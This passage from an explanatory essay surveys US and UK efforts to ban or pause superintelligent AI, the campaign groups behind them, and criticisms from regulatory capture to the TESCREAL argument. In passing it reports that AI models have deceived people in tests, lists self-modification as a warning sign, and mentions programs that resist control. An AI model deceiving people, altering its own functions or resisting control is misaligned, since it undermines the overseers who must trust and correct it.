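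A system would also count as superintelligent if it could destroy or disempower humanity, however narrow its other abilities. Regulators would have to judge this indirectly, so the bill also bans some warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these signs as a system helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, or modifying its own functions. Models have already deceived people in tests, so the ban, read strictly, could cover systems nowhere near superintelligence.

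A separate part of the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, "advanced" generally means that training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department could adjust every year. The EU's AI law uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations, so the pause would also cover some weaker models.

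During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this rule would stop developers from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault, and would prevent many of the experiments that Amodei and Bostrom think make extra time valuable. The length of the pause would also depend on the president, who would nominate the head of the department. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could appoint someone who wrote weak rules.

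People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to operate. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. Casar acknowledged that some people objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. If Amodei is right about how close behind Chinese companies are, those companies could take the lead before the department had finished hiring.

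Some employees of the leading laboratories support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. The campaign group Food & Water Watch tells potential signers of its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. The petition doesn't give a time period for this estimate or indicate how uncertain such figures are.

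Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee, where they remain, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

The November elections improved the proposed superintelligence ban's chances of passing, but not by enough. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them supported the ban, they would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. President Trump told the UN in September that "we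 will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), although he apparently meant AI in general. Narrower bills on reporting incidents or auditing AI that helps build other AI seem more likely to pass.

### The campaigners and their allies

Five groups have done much of the public campaigning about AI and human extinction. They agree about the danger more than about the remedy.

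| Group | Founded | Main request | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Open letters, polls, lobbying |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Make extinction risk a global priority; safety duties for the largest developers | Research, public statements, support for bills |
| MIRI | 2000 | A treaty against superintelligence, with limits on chips and research | Books, briefings, draft agreements |
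| ControlAI | 2023 | A ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems | Private meetings with legislators |
| PauseAI | 2023 | A treaty that pauses the largest training runs until they are safe and under democratic control | Volunteers and street protests |

ControlAI, which began in London, said by December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians backed its call for binding rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that there are now bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has instead proposed deterrence. In a 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he argued that the threat of sabotage by rivals would keep countries from racing to superintelligence.

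The campaigns have attracted people who disagree about most other things. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Axios reports that Sanders and Bannon both oppose new data centres. In November 2026, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House.

Such alliances work best when their members only have to stop something together. A conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley may also distrust a new federal department with power over an entire industry. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach".

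### Whether the warnings serve the companies

LeCun and Andreessen accuse AI companies of using frightening predictions to win rules that keep rivals out. Rules can do this because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Safety tests and lawyers costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The companies' behaviour has also given people reason for suspicion. Weeks after Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI law.

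The usual reply is that rules can exempt small companies. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, which suggests that large companies did not want such rules. They would have even less reason to seek a ban on the product they are all trying to build.

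Regulatory capture is a more plausible explanation of particular clauses than of the warnings as a whole. Some people who are very worried about AI make this narrower complaint. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, who liked Amodei's principles for legislation but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what they describe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project feared that Amodei's plan would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They think the rules would restrain large companies too little, whereas LeCun fears they would hurt small ones. A company could cause both problems by writing rules that are expensive to follow but don't make anyone safer.

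### One network or many voices

A second complaint is that officials hear the same few people through many organisations. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also funded several of the research groups that these advisers might consult. An official could hear a warning from a think tank, a university centre, a campaign group and an adviser without learning that one donor supported all four.

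Suppose the official starts out 50% confident that the danger is real, and each source is twice as likely to give a warning if it is real as if it is not. Four independent warnings should raise that confidence to 94%. If the last three only repeat the first, it should rise to just 67%. Many of the people giving the warnings have known each other for a long time, which suggests that their warnings are far from fully independent.

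Horizon replied that its funders do not choose its fellows or direct their work. Campaigners add that donors tend to find people who already agree with them, so a grant doesn't show that anyone changed their views for money. Hinton and Bengio also had long careers in machine learning before they took up the cause. The other side has a network too, including Leading the Future, a political fund set up to oppose strict AI laws. By late 2025, it had commitments of more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Shared funding is a good reason to count voices more carefully on both sides, but it doesn't change the strength of their arguments.

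### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues who had written a well-known paper with her on the dangers of language models criticised the pause letter for dwelling on imaginary future minds. They wanted the focus to be on harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, and large volumes of synthetic text and images. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to complain that the summit excluded the communities and workers most affected by AI.

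Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others about present harms such as bias or disinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

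This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that one fear drives out another. It is less informative about governments and newspapers, which do have limited time. A committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence cannot use it to discuss biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following years of coverage. Researchers would need to examine legislative agendas, budgets and news coverage over several years to test the critics' stronger claim.

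Some laws could serve both causes. Independent testing and incident reports could reveal both a biased program and one that resists control. But the causes compete where their remedies differ. A limit on training, for example, would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an existing program.

### The argument about ideological roots

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a deeper criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and ideas, inspired the race to build AGI, and inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of the British Eugenics Society.

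Bostrom's record gives the critics more recent evidence. In 1996 he wrote to the Extropians' list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His 2002 essay on existential risks included the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children, though he expected other developments to make this irrelevant.

Gebru and Torres think both sides of the public debate assume that AGI will determine the future, with one side promising paradise and the other warning of extinction. They think this assumption draws money towards AGI and makes the people already harmed by work on AGI seem unimportant. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI gives some support to their claim about the assumption's influence.

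The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to an early version of the argument in 2023. They said it grouped together movements with very different politics, overlooked left-wing transhumanists, and treated overlapping membership almost as a conspiracy. The label also covers both Yudkowsky and technologists who want superintelligence as soon as possible, although they want opposite things. An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Turing worried about thinking machines before most of these movements existed, and someone who rejects all seven could still conclude from the tests of 2026 that AI agents are hard to control.

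The history is more relevant to whose idea of a good future the companies are pursuing. Gebru and Torres advise building systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test, and no longer trying to build AGI. They do not share the campaigners' fear of a machine takeover, but a government that followed their advice would not allow anyone to build a superintelligence either.
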